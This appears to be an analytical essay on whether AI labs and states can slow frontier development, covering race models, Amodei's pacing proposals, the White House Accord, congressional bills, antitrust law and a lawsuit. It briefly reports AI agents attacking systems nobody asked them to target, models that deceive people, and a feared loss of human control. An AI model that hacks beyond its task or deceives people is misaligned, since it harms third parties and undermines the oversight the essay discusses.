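In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be for a selfish state to prefer to pause.

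In a simplified version with two equally capable states, a safe victory is worth 1 to a state, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, so each can expect 0.5. If only one races, it is certain to finish first but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*. A mutual pause can therefore hold if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a safe victory is good. But if one state is already racing, the other would give up its chance of winning by pausing and wouldn't reduce the danger, so it races too.

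This is what Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, in which both states would pause if they trusted each other. Both can also pause without trust if a catastrophe would be bad enough and a pausing state still has some chance of winning. When the states are closely matched and fear a catastrophe less, both race. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. A mutual pause is easier when the winner would gain a smaller advantage, or when there is some doubt that anyone can build superintelligence. Evidence that superintelligence is within reach could therefore speed up the race unless it also made both governments more afraid of a catastrophe.

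They argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, citing expert statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is proven safe. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition. Their argument also requires more than American public concern, because leaders in both countries would have to believe that the danger outweighs the potential gains.

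States may also find it harder than companies to see what their rivals are doing. Companies sell their models, and researchers who move between them bring information about their old employer's work. A military programme might never release its best model, and its staff can't resign and join the other side. If racing carried the 6% yearly risk from Fudenberg and Koh's example, cheating would be worthwhile for a government that could hide its progress for a year.

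## Agreements and laws that would bind every lab

A government can hold every company to a limit that none of them would accept alone. In July 2026, more than a thousand people at the leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to do this. By December, company leaders had called for a slower pace and signed an accord at the White House, and members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. None of this yet requires a lab to slow down.

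### What the employees asked for

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatories. They warn that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

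The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to use that option today. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A wide range of people could agree to this position, including several who set the pace at the labs. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

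The signatories also concede that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Critics of the labs had argued this for years, but these signatories include the labs' own research leaders. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The admission is useful, but an executive who has signed can also use it as an excuse to keep racing until the government acts.

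John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. He signed partly because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge", meaning that each lab's leaders know their rivals see the problem too, and know that their rivals know the same about them. This could matter a good deal, since in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples a firm would stop first if it saw even an 11% chance that its rival would follow.

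### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

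Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The value of a pause depends heavily on whether he is right. In Gan's model, too, delay helps only if researchers learn something in the meantime.

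Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Training would not have to halt. Anthropic committed to only the first of his three steps, giving evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says this will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

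Anthropic thus promised to make its work easier to inspect, but the limits on speed depended on other people. Inspection still matters, because labs that can't see one another's work have little reason to trust a promise to slow down. Anthropic's published reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Evaluators inside the company can see more than those reports contain, but METR's October assessment showed that Anthropic can still keep some of what they learn from the public.

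### How rivals and critics replied

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" on X. Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its AI development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's proposals, that Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

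The labs could agree without committing to anything, since a lab can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Altman's message to his staff was more informative than Musk's post because it concerned what OpenAI might do, but he was only "considering" a slowdown and could still decide against one.

Some critics accepted that the danger was real but objected to who was raising it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had just reported two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could benefit from rules that kept its competitors behind it. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of "regulatory capture",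 in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

Whether this charge is fair depends on the details of the rule. Expensive audits would favour large companies, and a cap on everyone's training would preserve the leader's advantage. But a rule that slowed only models beyond the existing frontier would mostly affect the leader, and companies still catching up could continue. Amodei's later proposals apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms but could still hinder a challenger just as it caught up with the leader.

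Other critics fear that a slowdown would help China. Parekh reports that Amodei himself estimates American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American labs took the extra year or two he wants and Chinese labs kept their present pace, the lead would disappear. So Amodei needs China to slow down too, either by agreement or because it can't get enough advanced chips. He proposes trying both, but tighter export controls may make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese critics have already called the American proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

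In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This claim is more plausible for a delay of a few months than for a two-year delay.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI, and Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

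1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work.
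4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way. The arrangement makes it harder for managers to ignore a warning, because someone above them also hears it. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have heard those warnings and asked what the executives had done about them.

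But the accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it and no limit on how fast they develop AI. A lab could have all four layers and still double its spending on capability research. In Gan's model, labs raced harder when they had to do more safety work but could choose their own speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

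The accord leaves room for something stronger. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text mentions that governments might eventually write the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes how Amodei called the accord "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as a finished achievement.

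The US government has done less with China. In his second pacing essay, published on 30 November, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI or show either government what the other was training in secret.

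### Did the labs slow down?

Anthropic has done the most. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its security by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

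Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were moving, including some of the most senior. Anthropic's pause on general releases will last until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. If its lead over another American lab is three months, a six-week delay gives up almost half of it. Amodei describes the measures as experiments and not permanent commitments.

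There is much less sign of restraint elsewhere. On the day of the White House signing, OpenAI announced products to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors, although Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Over the next two months, Google and OpenAI kept releasing stronger models, as did Anthropic until its pause.

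Release dates are a poor guide to research, because a model launched in November may have started training before September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures research more directly. In October, the company's AI agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and completed an estimated 46% of them without help, compared with 23% in March. The median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A company that had decided to slow its research might still use AI this heavily for safety work, but OpenAI's figures don't suggest a general slowdown.

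METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) examines how quickly OpenAI's base models, which have only learned to predict text, have improved. Pretraining loss measures how badly such a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. If the loss is *L*, measured with natural logarithms, then *e*^*L* is the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. When the loss falls from 0.7 to 0.6, perplexity falls from about 2.0 to 1.8.

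METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would be expected to slow, because each further reduction in loss usually takes a larger increase in computing power. So the labs' leaders were calling for a slower pace while progress on this measure was the fastest it had been in years.

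This doesn't prove that the September appeals failed. METR's figure covers one company and averages most of a year, so a modest slowdown in the autumn might not show up in it. But by early December, the only clear public evidence of a slowdown since the appeals came from Anthropic, which had made the most prominent appeal.

### A speed limit that someone could measure

A law requiring companies to slow down works only if a regulator can tell when a company has broken it. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and capability thresholds. A company that passed a threshold without matching gains in safety would have to stop training or deploying the model.

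The speed limit is the most precise of these. A company that trained a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which still lets its safety and security teams use the model immediately.

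Some arithmetic shows what the wait would do. Suppose a new model makes research *k* times as fast as the old one did. During a wait of *W* days, researchers still have the old model, so they don't lose the whole period. The delay is

*W*(1 − 1/*k*)

| | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| **New model makes research 1.25 times as fast** | 3 days lost | 18 days lost |
| **Twice as fast** | 7 days lost | 45 days lost |
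| **Ten times as fast** | 13 days lost | 81 days lost |

The rule therefore has little effect while AI speeds up research only modestly, and its effect grows as the speedup does. It also limits how often AI can build its own successor. If each generation had to wait before working on the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait only about four.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI would escape human control after six more generations of Claude. Even if all progress stopped during each 14-day wait, Anthropic would gain only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference. Anthropic's own rule therefore provides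 less than a quarter of the delay that Amodei recommends for everyone.

Häggström's main objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its rivals must do the same. He supports a position its advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", on the principle that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Scott Alexander has argued against that position, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument. Amodei responds to such demands by saying that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. That is a reason not to stop permanently, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic can wait 14 days but not 60.

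The regulator would still have to define "significantly", because a waiting period applies only to models that are "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid it by making a series of small improvements, none large enough to count. Perplexity might be a useful measure, and Parekh reports that Amodei has credited OpenAI with suggesting it. Regulators could test every base model on the same secret text and start the waiting period whenever one beat the record by a set amount. But perplexity captures little of what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, so a company could build a much more capable agent without changing its base model.

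### Checking that labs obey

Inspectors can easily count the days if they can see which model each engineer is using. Company logs record this, and evaluators with employee-like access could check them. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the engineer is using the model for. Work that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its abilities, so a company could describe much of its capability research as safety work. A rule that kept the new model away from everyone, including the safety team, would be simpler to enforce but would waste much of the time the delay was meant to provide.

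Inspectors also need independence. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is bank supervisors, who work for the state and can order a bank to change what it does. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation can lose access by criticising the company too strongly. A law could prevent this by letting a regulator choose the evaluators and forbidding companies to remove them.

### Why labs can't simply agree among themselves

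American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would wait longer for better products, and the companies might save billions on computing. Such an agreement would look much like a cartel, even if everyone who signed it was worried about safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

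*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI, would have each developer test its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer and the other developers all pause certain research and development until they have investigated the danger. A developer that pauses by itself is probably safe from antitrust law, because a company can delay its own product whenever it likes. The legal risk arises when competitors agree to pause too, but their agreement also makes the pause fair to the developer that found the danger. The proposal concludes that coordinated pausing is promising but must overcome practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law.

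Companies can lawfully ask Congress for a rule together, and sharing safety methods carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on launch dates. The regular meetings in the White House Accord are probably among the safer activities, as long as nobody discusses how long to wait. To coordinate a delay, companies need either an exemption from Congress or a regulator that sets the limit itself, in which case they don't have to agree on anything. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason for a lab to want legislation, but it doesn't justify a lab's refusal to slow down on its own.

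### The proposals in Congress

Three major proposals were before Congress on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which matches Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed.

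| | What could hold a lab back | How outsiders would check |
|---|---|---|
| **White House Accord** | Nothing beyond the company's own promise | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Evaluations and the approval process |
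| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly addresses the speed of development. The MONITOR Act mainly requires approval before release, which would make launches safer and hold every company to the same requirement. But a lab waiting for approval could still use its new model to build the next one, as labs do now when they delay a release. The FRONTIER Act gives the government power to stop a dangerous model but sets no binding standards for companies in advance, so much would depend on who ran the regulator.

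The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers, the victim could make the developer pay. In the two-lab game, a lab that cut corners would then bear some of the damage it caused. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability alongside regulation, because neither thinks liability alone could ensure safety. A company can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or that nobody survives.

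Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it passed, so they would not start until June 2028 even if Congress had passed it on the day Transformer described it. Amodei feared in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents could be possible within 6 to 12 months. On his timetable, the speed limit would arrive at least nine months late. Congress could give the regulator a temporary power to impose a waiting period immediately and let it work out the finer standards later.

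The politics are difficult too. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer. Bills lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

American law cannot directly control what a Chinese company trains in China. Congress can keep a foreign company's services off the American market and restrict the chips it can buy, and Amodei supports three bills meant to tighten the chip restrictions. But once a company publishes a model's weights, people can copy them across borders. A strict American law would therefore work best for the first year or so, while American labs are still ahead, and would need a foreign counterpart after that. An international AGI project could provide one, but two countries could also apply the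 same waiting period separately and let each other's inspectors check it.

### Asking a court to stop development

Rather than wait for Congress, non-profits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

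A court order would bind all five companies at once, and they wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to obey it. It would not cover Chinese labs or American companies that the non-profits didn't sue. A judge would also have to decide which models count as the most advanced and when work could resume, with much less technical help than a specialised regulator would have. Whatever its chances, the suit gives executives a reason to be less frank, because lawyers will advise them not to warn publicly about catastrophe if plaintiffs can use those warnings against their companies.
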